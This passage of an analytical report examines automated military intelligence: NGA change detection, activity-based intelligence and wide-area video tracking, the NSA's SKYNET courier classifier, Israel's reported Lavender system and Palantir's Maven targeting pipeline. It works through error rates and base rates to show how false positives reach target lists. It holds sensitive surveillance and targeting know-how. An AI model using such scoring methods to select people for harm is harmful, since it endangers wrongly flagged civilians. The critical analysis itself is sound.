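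Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in June 2025 that "no human hands" take part in making or distributing some of the agency's intelligence products, and that these are labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the exploitation, the dissemination or both. Software also fills in the label. Whitworth said commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know when a product was machine-generated so that they could ask further questions.

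The label is a sensible precaution, but NGA would not release the template or its full wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes an error rate. Whitworth also said that a human might need to double-check the model's work in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. That suggests the agency treats its most dangerous uses differently, though he did not say exactly which uses require a check. If the software misses a change at a missile site, it may send out no product, and the president would then see no label that could prompt a question.

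### The choice of places and of the older picture

Someone has to choose which places to monitor before the software can compare images. Vantor's Site Sentry service, for example, monitors hundreds of locations at once, according to GPS Daily's *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space*. That is a lot for an analyst to watch, but it covers very little of the Earth. The chosen sites are probably places that already interested someone, so the service is good at finding new activity at a known base but cannot find an unknown base elsewhere, however accurate the software is.

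To get round this limit, at least for its maps, NGA invited companies in June 2026 to propose a system that would search the whole world for changes. Washington Technology's *NGA wants ideas for automatically spotting changes in its geospatial data* (2026) explains that existing tools need a user who already knows where to look, and that finding the changes that justify a new map is still largely manual. Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*, reports that the agency asked for quarterly worldwide notices of changes as small as 100 square metres. The system would show where something had changed but would not have to identify it. NGA's solicitation, *Foundation GEOINT (FG) Change Detection (CD) Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)*, states that the project had no funding yet.

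A quarterly search would suit roads and buildings, but a convoy could arrive and leave between two pictures. The search would also need far fewer false alarms than current research methods produce. In one test, Bou and colleagues' software wrongly flagged 0.45 percent of unchanged pixels, against 2.51 percent for an earlier rival method. Over one square kilometre, 0.45 percent is 4,500 square metres, enough for 45 false patches of the size NGA asked about. Open desert would probably produce fewer than the built-up scenes in that test, but the world has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Bou and colleagues argue that avoiding false alarms often matters more in large-scale use than drawing the edges of a change precisely. That is reasonable for a mapmaker, but someone watching for an invasion would accept many more false alarms to avoid a miss.

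The older picture, known as the baseline, determines what counts as new. Suppose an army builds vehicle shelters on a farm in March. They will appear as a change if a June picture is compared with one from February, but not with one from May. If the software always uses the most recent earlier picture, it can flag the shelters only once. An analyst who dismisses that alert, or is too busy to open it, will not get another, because the shelters are now part of the baseline.

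Keeping the February picture as a permanent baseline avoids this, but the software will then keep flagging the shelters along with every barn and road built since. Using a picture from the same month of the previous year reduces false alarms from snow and leaves, but adds a year's ordinary construction to the results. NGA has asked for comparisons over anything from days to years, which would let an analyst try several baselines, but only if the analyst already has a reason to look at the farm. A baseline can also be too old, and old imagery was involved in the case of a school in Minab, Iran, that stayed on a US target list. If the shelters were already there in the first clear picture, every later comparison will correctly show no change.

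## How analysts infer activity from movement over time

Analysts can use object detection when they know what kind of thing to look for, such as a white pickup truck, and change detection when they know where to look. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American analysts often knew neither. The people who planted roadside bombs lived in ordinary houses and drove ordinary cars, so a single picture of them showed nothing unusual. In response, analysts developed activity-based intelligence (ABI), in which they store everything that sensors and people report from an area, with its time and place, and then search for events that coincide.

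Trajectory's *A Better Toolbox* (2012) describes how activity-based intelligence (ABI) began. After 2001, special operations forces started combining imagery with intercepted calls and informants' reports. Between about 2004 and 2006, imagery analysts deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan loaded data from several intelligence disciplines into one database. Location was the only field all the data shared, so they looked up what else had happened at an address to move from one part of a terrorist network to the next. They later called this "geo-chaining". Officials soon promoted ABI as an answer to data overload. Michael Vickers, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, told a 2012 conference that "volume must become our friend".

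### The four principles

Patrick Biltgen and Stephen Ryan set out four principles in their textbook *Activity-Based Intelligence* (2016), long extracts of which appear in *Lecture on The Challenge of Counterintelligence Cultures* (2020):

- Index by location ("georeference to discover"). Every item gets a time and place as it arrives, before anyone judges whether it matters. Sometimes this takes ingenuity. A poem about a summer day may name no place, but the poet wrote it somewhere.
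- Treat all sources alike ("data neutrality"). A foot patrol's note may be as useful as a secret satellite picture.
- Let old data answer new questions ("sequence neutrality"). David Gauthier, who led ABI at NGA, gave Trajectory the example of storing the licence plate of every vehicle in Baghdad. Most would never matter, but a few might after an attack.
- Combine before interpreting ("integration before exploitation"). Analysts put the sources together first and study them in detail afterwards.

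Ordinarily an agency chooses a target, points a sensor at it and interprets the result. In ABI the target comes out at the end.

Combining data first also removes a filter built into agencies' procedures. Normally the specialists in each kind of data pass on only what seems important by itself. Biltgen and Ryan argue that several items can each seem unimportant alone and still be significant together. Atwood's *Activity Based Intelligence Revolutionizing Military Intelligence Analysis* (2015) illustrates this with the chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013. The White House said the United States had collected signs of preparations during the three days before the attack. Atwood suggests that an imagery analyst might have dismissed activity at a site as routine, but would have looked again on hearing of an intercepted order to use chemical weapons. The scenario is hypothetical, and it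 has the same weakness as the inquiries into the Detroit attempt, because Atwood already knew which items to bring together.

### Cameras that cover a town

ABI can use any data with a time and place, but wide-area motion imagery suits it especially well. This is video of a whole town or district, usually taken from an aircraft that circles overhead for hours. The Army's Constant Hawk and the Air Force and Marines' Angel Fire grew out of a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory camera project for monitoring nuclear proliferation, according to Science & Technology Review's *From Video to Knowledge* (2011). Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force hung under Reaper drones, covered 4 by 4 kilometres in its first version and 10 by 10 in its second, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A Predator's ordinary video covers about 0.1 by 0.1 kilometres, by Atwood's figures, so the first Gorgon Stare covered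 1,600 times as much ground.

The wider view has less detail. These cameras typically take one or two greyscale frames a second, and each pixel covers 20 to 50 centimetres. At that resolution, a car is 9 to 22 pixels long, and a person seen from above is one to three pixels across.

ARGUS-IS, a later system from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, combined 368 phone-camera chips to produce a 1.8-billion-pixel image. Published figures for it differ. Science & Technology Review gives an area of 100 square kilometres at 12 frames a second, and the design paper, *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas* (2008), discusses 15-centimetre pixels. The area and pixel size can't both be right, since 1.8 billion pixels of that size cover only about 40 square kilometres. Defense Media Network gives consistent figures of 8 by 8 kilometres, 20-centimetre pixels and five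 frames a second.

ARGUS-IS produced several terabytes of data a minute, but its radio link carried 274 megabits a second, so the aircraft could not send most of the data to the ground. The designers therefore provided at least 65 small video windows that people on the ground could move around the scene. At full detail, 65 windows cover about 1 percent of the picture. The system also sent small images of moving vehicles from the whole area, but people on the ground could not see anything else outside the windows at the time.

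Analysts could not have watched all the video the sensors collected. Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, said that Gorgon Stare and a similar programme called Blue Devil generated 53 terabytes a day, or "12 years of video", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Watching one day's video once would take about 13,000 people, each working an eight-hour shift. James said in the magazine's *Focusing ISR* that he had roughly 6,000 analysts across the entire ground network.

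Jiang and Willett (2016) observe in *Online Data Thinning via Multi-Subspace Tracking* that people mostly used the recordings after something had happened. When a bomb went off, an analyst could rewind to the moment someone placed it, follow that person's car back to where it had started, and see who else had visited that place. Livermore's software could list every vehicle that had stopped at a given spot that day.

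### Why tracks break

Software follows a car by matching detections from frame to frame, as in ordinary drone video, but here each detection is only a moving dot. A chain of matched dots is called a track.

*Vehicle Tracking in Wide Area Motion Imagery via Stochastic Progressive Association* (Elliethy and Sharma, 2017) gives several reasons why it is hard to match vehicles from one frame to the next. Vehicles cover so few pixels that they look alike, and trees, bridges and buildings hide them. At one or two frames a second, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour moves 7 to 14 metres between frames. That is more than its own length, so the nearest dot in the next frame may be the car behind. If the car stops, software that relies on movement loses it, according to *Exploring Local Context for Multi-target Tracking in Wide Area Aerial Surveillance* (2016). Sun glinting off a surface can also produce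 a track for a vehicle that doesn't exist.

Considering many frames together helps to match the dots that belong to one car, because a car that has been driving steadily north will probably continue. But the number of possible tracks grows exponentially with the number of frames. If each dot has five plausible matches in the next frame, one car has 5⁹ possible routes over ten frames, or nearly two million. Elliethy and Sharma rule out matches that do not fit a road map, and at each stage reconsider mainly the least certain matches. They report a significant improvement over rival methods. One earlier method joins short stretches of track first and cannot correct mistakes in them later.

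Even a very low error rate matters over a long chain. If each match is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, then for n matches:

P(whole track correct) = pⁿ

Tracking a vehicle through a 20-minute drive filmed at two frames a second requires about 2,400 matches between frames. If errors are independent and 99.9 percent of matches are right, the whole track is right only 9 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, it is right 79 percent of the time. Real errors cluster at junctions and bridges, where an analyst can check the matches by eye. But if the route has ten such places and the chance of getting each one right is 90 percent, the track leads to the correct house only 35 percent of the time.

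Geo-chaining then links one address to another. Suppose that 80 percent of tracks are correct and that a wrong track always leads to an innocent address. Suppose also that ten vehicles visit each address in a week. At an address the bombers use, two of the ten belong to their network, and at an innocent address none do.

| Step | Addresses on the list | Expected number in the network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
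| Trace the bomber's car back to where it set out | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Follow the ten vehicles that called there | 10 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Follow the ten that called at each of those | 100 | 2.0 | 2% |

Perfect tracking would raise the last figure only to 4 percent. Most of the decline occurs because cousins, neighbours and bakers also visit a bomb-maker's house.

Another source can recover much of what the chain loses, which is the best argument for combining data. Suppose intercepted calls, independently of the video, point to 90 percent of the network's addresses and 5 percent of the innocent ones. If analysts keep only those of the last hundred addresses that the calls also point to, about seven remain, of which nearly two belong to the network. That list would be very useful to an investigator, though five of the seven households would have nothing to do with bombs.

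### From following a known person to selecting unknown ones

A pattern of life describes the usual movements and contacts of a person, place or group. Analysts traditionally build one for somebody they have already identified. They learn where he sleeps and who visits, so that soldiers can find him at home or notice when his routine changes. The U.S. Army's *Eyes in the sky providing more than 5000 hours of coverage* describes units using an airborne sensor to see who was entering and leaving their area, and Constant Hawk to plan operations around a compound.

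Biltgen and Ryan start with the activity of many people and narrow it down to individuals of interest. Analysts usually can't observe a person directly, so they observe a proxy, such as a car, a phone or a credit card, and have to infer who is using it.

The CIA went furthest in selecting targets by behaviour with its signature strikes, which it began using widely in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008. In these strikes, the attacker does not know the targets' names and selects them because their behaviour matches a set of signs of militancy. President Obama continued the practice and allowed it in Yemen in 2012. The National Security Agency used similar reasoning in SKYNET, a programme that searched phone records for suspects.

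Defenders of long surveillance say it prevents hasty strikes and reveals where civilians are. A crew that has watched a compound for three weeks may know when the children leave for school and can wait until then. The crew over Uruzgan had watched for only three and a half hours and had no record of the road's normal traffic. Such a record might have shown families travelling together before dawn.

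Long surveillance can reveal civilians at a site if they go outdoors. In January 2015, a US strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that April that the government had believed no civilians were present, based on intelligence that included hundreds of hours of surveillance. The captors had presumably kept the hostages inside, so more video would probably not have helped.

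Critics of signature strikes object that ordinary life produces the same signs as militant activity. In May 2012, The New York Times reported a joke among American officials that the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks and thought it had found a training camp. A large gathering of men would also look much the same from the air whether they were militants or civilians. After a strike at Datta Khel, Pakistan, in March 2011, residents and Pakistani officials said that it had killed about 40 people, mostly civilians meeting to settle a quarrel over a mine. American officials maintained that the dead were militants.

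Coincidence alone can implicate many people. Suppose a city has 100,000 vehicles and 20 bombings, and that any innocent vehicle has a 1 percent chance of passing close to a given site in the hour before the explosion. An analyst who searches for vehicles near at least three of the bombings will get about 100 innocent ones. The real number would probably be higher because people do not drive at random. For example, a taxi driver who works on a frequently bombed road will match repeatedly.

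The signs also depend on what the analyst expects a militant to do. The drone crew over Uruzgan counted dawn prayer as a sign. Biltgen and Ryan warn that software for scrolling through events in time order encourages people to assume that one event caused another when it only came first. *Activity-Based Intelligence in Mixed Reality* (Mitchell, Kenney and colleagues, 2019) favours the method but cites evidence that exposure to technology is associated with overconfidence in one's own analysis. Such errors are hard to correct in a signature strike, because if nobody knew who the targets were beforehand and nobody identifies the bodies, the attacker can't measure the precision of its signature.

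Biltgen and Ryan's book treats coincidences only as hints about where to look. A list that is 2 percent or even 27 percent correct can be worth investigating, but it does not justify killing the people on it. Watching someone for longer helps only if it can also show that the suspicion is wrong. In Kabul, following Zemari Ahmadi's car for eight hours strengthened the suspicion against him.

### Whether keeping everything reduces overload

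ABI saves viewing time. After an explosion, an analyst can go straight to the relevant ten minutes of footage instead of watching a full day of the town's traffic. This helps investigators far more than it helps anyone trying to prevent an explosion, because they have no event to start from.

It also gives agencies a reason to keep everything. Biltgen and Ryan write that there can never be "too much" data and that storage space and cost should be the only limits. They argue that ABI grows more powerful with volume because correlations become more likely, but accidental correlations become more likely too. If the records in the bombing example cover 40 attacks instead of 20 and the analyst still requires three matches, the number of innocent vehicles rises from about 100 to about 750. But if the bomber's car was near three of the first 20 sites and appears at the same rate in the rest, the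 analyst can require six matches. There is then only about a one in four chance that any innocent vehicle would match. More data therefore helps analysts if they require more matches as it accumulates, but otherwise it produces more false leads.

Atwood predicted that ABI would let the military stop exploiting about 80 percent of its data and concentrate on the relevant 20 percent, saving staff and money. These figures come from a conference presentation and do not appear to be measurements. The 80 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Shanahan's later estimate of 6 to 12 percent for one wide-area sensor. Gauthier wanted analysts to record what they had viewed and judged insignificant, so that computers could search that as well. This might improve later searches, but it would add to analysts' work.

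Some engineers would rather discard the ordinary material early. Jiang and Willett's software learns what is normal in a scene and gives each patch of the image a score:

anomaly score = −log f(x)

The software scores each patch of an image by how improbable it is, given recent imagery. A person on an empty road scores high and the surrounding trees score low, so the aircraft sends down only the person. This keeps the radio traffic and the analyst's workload manageable, but it conflicts with the activity-based intelligence (ABI) principle of keeping data for questions nobody has asked yet. The filter leaves out ordinary events, which make up most of a pattern of life, and it would give a low score to a bomber who drives like everyone else.

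Language models are the newest tool for searching these accumulated records. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, said they can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and identify patterns across time, according to CSIS. In March 2026, Palantir described loading detections from drone sensors into an AI agent, which produced insights and recommended next steps. CSIS reports no error rate for either use. An error rate would be useful partly because 10,000 detections form about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million looks meaningful by chance, the analyst gets about 50 false leads, and a language model can write a plausible explanation for each.

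## How phone and other personal data are used to score people as suspects

A mobile phone identifies itself to the network wherever it goes, unlike a car in wide-area video, which is an anonymous dot that tracking software loses under bridges. The phone company records who called whom, when, for how long and through which tower. These records are called metadata because they describe a communication without including its content. An agency that collects them for a whole country gets a rough record of most adults' movements and a list of their contacts.

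No staff could read a collection of that size. At one minute per phone, the records of 55 million phones would take one person about 460 working years. Analysts can avoid most of this work by starting with a suspect's number and looking up only its contacts. But to find suspects nobody has identified yet, they have to search everyone's records, and a single call record rarely looks suspicious by itself. So software scores every phone by how closely its use resembles a suspect's, and analysts examine the highest-scoring phones first.

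### SKYNET's search for al-Qaeda couriers

The best-documented example is SKYNET, an NSA programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept published two slide presentations about it, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, in *SKYNET* (2015). NSA had good reason to look for couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one, partly through phone-calling patterns.

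NSA obtained call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. An overview presentation published by The Intercept lists questions NSA wanted to answer, such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. It also lists habits NSA considered suspicious, including only receiving calls and often swapping SIM cards, changing handsets or switching the phone off. Together, the travel, calls and habits describe a phone's pattern of life.

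The other presentation, from June 2012, describes an experiment in which NSA started with seven "selectors", its term for identifiers such as a phone number and its SIM card. NSA believed these seven belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It wanted to find similar ones among about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. Fewer than 55 million people were involved, because a person with two SIM cards counts twice. NSA described each selector with 80 features, such as how many different towers it used and how many calls it received a day.

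The first method averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. This worked badly because, to catch half the couriers, the NSA had to set the threshold so low that 20 percent of ordinary phones also passed.

NSA then tried a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it used more than 12 towers this week and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. Each sequence of answers leads to a classification of the phone's user as a courier or not. A training program chooses the questions that best separate the known couriers from everyone else.

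A single tree tends to learn coincidences in its examples, such as one courier's habit of calling on Tuesdays. To reduce this, the program builds hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of the phones, and considers only a random selection of the features for each question. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's, so 430 trees out of 500 would give 0.86. The trees can also detect combinations that an average would hide, such as travelling often while mostly receiving calls. A lorry driver travels like a courier but makes many calls, and a pensioner may only receive calls but stays at home.

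To test the random forest, the NSA trained it on six of the seven couriers and scored the one left out, repeating this until it had scored all seven. It compared their scores with those of 100,000 randomly chosen phones, whose users it assumed were innocent. According to the slides, the forest could find couriers with very few false alarms "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

NSA later added more training examples. It searched its own intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell again. The last two columns here follow from the rates:

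| Method | False-alarm rate with half the couriers found | False alarms among 100,000 phones | Same rate among 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 20,000 | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with added examples | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

A false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent sounds excellent, but whether it is depends on how many couriers there are to find. The slides give no estimate. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that there were 2,000 among the 55 million. The software would find 1,000 of them and also flag 99,000 other people, so

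precision = 1,000 / (1,000 + 99,000) = 1 percent.

At the lower rate of 0.008 percent, it would flag 5,400 phones, of which 1,000, or about 19 percent, would be couriers'. The answer changes a great deal with the assumption:

| Couriers assumed to exist | Found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

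Al-Qaeda's senior leaders were a small group in hiding and are unlikely to have employed thousands of couriers. The top row is probably closest to the truth if NSA was looking only for those couriers. The lower rows become more realistic if it was looking for anyone who moved messages for any armed group.

Even so, one analyst could check all 5,400 phones flagged at the lower rate, at an hour each, in less than three years of working time and, on the middle assumption, would find 1,000 couriers.

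NSA also ran the forest on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. It was already monitoring 21 of them, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. Of the top 100, it was already monitoring six, compared with 0.13 expected by chance, which NSA correctly described as a 46-fold improvement. It took this as a sign that it was "on the right track".

This check is weaker than it looks because the phones NSA already monitored were only ones that somebody had found suspicious, perhaps for the same travel habits that the forest had learned. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The number of monitored phones in the top 500 rose from five to 21 after NSA added phone numbers from its reports to the training examples, but NSA often monitors the phones that appear in its reports. The slides do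 not mention removing those examples before counting, so some of the 21 may be phones that NSA had labeled as belonging to couriers.

### Seven examples

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the experiment after the slides came out. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he said there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its accuracy figures were worthless. He told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

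The charge about using the same records doesn't apply to the seven couriers, because NSA left out each one in turn. The rest of his criticism holds. Finding half of the seven means finding three or four, and a detector that finds four of seven could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent. The false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent is also imprecise because it rests on only eight phones. With so few, the true number of false alarms among 55 million could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. If there were 2,000 couriers in Pakistan, about two of those eight "innocent" phones would have belonged to couriers.

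The seven were also all couriers NSA had caught. A courier who used a phone differently, or carried none, would not be among the examples, so the forest would have learned nothing about him. "Half" therefore means half of the couriers who resemble those already found. Adding trees doesn't help, because they are all trained on the same few phones.

The added examples cut false alarms but slightly worsened the result on another of NSA's measures, which depends mainly on whether a courier ranks near the very top of the list. NSA presented its results as preliminary and wrote that it hoped the detector would perform well "in the wild".

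### Ahmad Zaidan and the question of strikes

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA believed it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide includes his photograph and a watchlist number, and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

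Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once and received several of his taped messages, so he travelled to the places where al-Qaeda's contacts lived and spoke to people who knew them. The software was right only in the narrow sense that he used his phone like a courier. Letters from bin Laden's house show that al-Qaeda dealt with him as a journalist, and that bin Laden worried someone might be tracking him.

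Zaidan was already under suspicion before he was scored, since his watchlist number indicates that the government had a file on him. The people who made the slide knew his profession and still used him to show how well the programme worked. If Zaidan's account is true, a human reviewer had not corrected the error even though his profession was on the same page. No public evidence contradicts his account.

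Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the method may have led NSA to mislabel thousands of innocent Pakistanis. The slides don't support the further conclusion, drawn by some readers, that the United States was killing people because of their scores. In the overview presentation, the last stage is "analytic triage", where a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that such an algorithm was more likely to be used to inform analysts than to make decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

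Popular Science reports that US drones have killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 phones that the first version of the forest alone would have flagged. This also suggests that a high score did not mean death. Zaidan later sued the US government, arguing that his place in SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this "mere speculation" and noted that he had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The court was ruling on whether he could sue and did not investigate how NSA used the scores.

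None of this proves that the scores played no part in strikes. Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about SKYNET. A score might have led to surveillance, which led to a file and then a strike. By then an analyst might not have known that the suspicion had started with a classifier.

### Lavender and the 37,000 names

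In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as targets. His sources were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

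By these accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It used photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Officers chose the threshold, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

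Human Rights Watch also examined a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which only known militants are labelled and the unlabelled people may include other militants. SKYNET's experiment, by contrast, counted everyone else as innocent. Developers using positive-unlabelled learning have to assume something about how many hidden militants there are or how they differ from the known ones.

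Ynetnews reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after the intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and found 90 percent correct. If the sample came from people Lavender had marked, 90 percent is its precision, and about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were marked wrongly. +972, quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, wrote that some of those marked had only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

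Precision was higher here than in the SKYNET example because targets were far more common. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 false alarms is a false-alarm rate of 0.17 percent, almost the same as the first SKYNET forest's 0.18 percent. But the Israeli military says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants in Gaza, so perhaps one resident in 70 was a target, compared with one phone in 27,500 in the courier example.

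The 90 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Meyer reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, who are civilians. If the army defined "operative" too broadly, checking a sample against that definition would not reveal the error. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (2025), a philosophy of science paper, argues more generally that existing AI definitions of "terrorist" are hard to justify. It says machine learning should at most help to identify particular individuals already deemed terrorists, which would rule out using it to pick new suspects out of a population.

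War also changes what the data means. Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, wrote a book in 2021 about a "target machine" much like Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, his signs of suspicion included belonging to a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. To use invented numbers, if 20 percent of militants and 2 percent of civilians change address in a given month of peacetime, moving multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If bombing raises those figures to 80 and 70 percent, moving multiplies the odds by only 1.14, which makes it nearly useless as evidence. A model that still gives moving its old weight will mark many displaced civilians as suspects. It is not publicly known whether Lavender's developers adjusted for this.

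### What a 20-second review can catch

One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male (Longreads, 2024). Officers did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. The 20-second figure is one person's account of his own practice, though others described similarly brief checks.

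Checking the sex of a phone's user can catch some mistakes, such as a phone that a militant has given to his wife, but it cannot detect a wrongly marked man. If half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people had been women, the check would have removed 1,850 people and left about 5 percent of the list wrong. But most of the wrongly marked people were probably men, because the examples of militants were men.

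An Israeli intelligence source had earlier said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation, but this is doubtful for a list of 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts could finish it in a little over nine weeks. That would have delayed many strikes, and an hour may be too short for a difficult case, but a large intelligence service could do it. Time was short partly because commanders wanted more targets. An officer quoted by Ynetnews said they were "always pressuring us" to provide more.

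Errors also accumulated after the review. The army reportedly used another tool, "Where's Daddy?", to alert operators when a marked person's phone entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a tool with this function, but not how it worked. It warned that phone location is too imprecise for this purpose and that people in wartime swap phones. If 90 percent of the names are right and the right man has the phone 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), only 72 percent of alerts correctly place a militant at the location. The marked person's relatives might be at home whether or not the alert is correct. Abraham's sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative.

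The army also used phone data to estimate where civilians were. Soon after the war began, officers showed journalists a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, coloured by how many residents had left, based partly on the locations of more than a million phones. But Israel had cut the electricity supply, and a family whose phones have run out of charge looks the same in such data as a family that has left. Human Rights Watch warned that commanders might therefore wrongly conclude that an area was nearly empty.

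### The Israeli military's denial and later reports

After Abraham's investigation appeared, the Israeli military denied having AI that identifies members of terrorist groups or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", as quoted by Meyer. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's presentation a year earlier, unless the tool he described was no longer in use.

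The military's fuller statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, does not repeat the claim that no system predicts who is a terrorist. It says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives and that a person's inclusion can't be the sole basis for an attack. It also says that an analyst must identify each target and an authorised officer must approve it before an operational commander decides whether to strike. The statement gives no error rate, number of people marked or minimum review time.

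Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what happens after the software's initial screening. Both sides agree that Lavender combines data about people and that a person is involved before a strike. The rules could require an independent examination, and an officer under pressure could still satisfy them in 20 seconds. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected. If analysts rejected almost none of the 37,000 names even though the system was known to be wrong about one in ten, the reviews were not working.

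Some of the doubts came from inside the Israeli military, where senior officers reportedly debated the quality of intelligence gathered with AI and whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post. The debate has not slowed the spread of these systems. During the 2026 war with Iran, the commander of Matzpen, the military's data and applications unit, described working in "a jungle of information" and praised software that gave headquarters, pilots and soldiers the same data, according to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*.

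According to Noon Post, an outlet strongly critical of Israel, The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had also built a language model trained on large amounts of Palestinian text and speech. An officer could reportedly ask it who had spoken angrily about the army near Hebron in the past week. Noon Post suggests that people could be arrested or killed because of the answers, but gives no example of this. Answering such a question requires the content of calls as well as the metadata, so the model could correct some errors that SKYNET could not. For example, it could identify someone who often calls militants as a journalist arranging interviews. But anger at the army is common in an occupied city, so very few of the people listed for expressing it would be militants, however well the model interpreted Arabic.

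## How Maven Smart System turns detections into targets

Maven Smart System is Palantir's map and targeting software. It shows US forces detections from drone video and satellite images alongside intercepted signals, radar and the positions of their own units. In Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson compared the display to Google Earth and said people had described it to her as "Windows for war". Manson reported that the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since.

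### From a box on the map to a strike

An early version of the system ran in an Army exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck that launches guided rockets.

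The current process has more steps. CSIS pieced it together from Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir's documents. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Combining the two accounts gives roughly this sequence:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does | What that person sees |
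|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Puts the feeds on one map | Chooses which data to display | The chosen data |
| Detection | Runs detection models over images and video | Chooses which models to use | A list of models |
| Validation | Draws a yellow box around each possible object | Accepts or rejects the label | The box and the image around it |
| Nomination | Carries the accepted object forward as a possible target | Checks that it is a lawful target and gives it a priority | Its location and whatever else the map holds about it |
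| Weapon choice | Ranks the aircraft and launchers that could hit it | Picks one | Time to strike, distance and fuel |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses | The request that the staff prepared |
| Assessment | Shows the site and stores the damage report | Judges whether the strike worked | Video or images of the result |

The person who accepts or rejects the yellow box is probably the last one whose main job is to look at the image. By the time the request reaches a commander, the object has a name, a location, a priority and an assigned weapon. The commander can still open the image in the same system, which is an improvement on Uruzgan, where the captain had only a radio.

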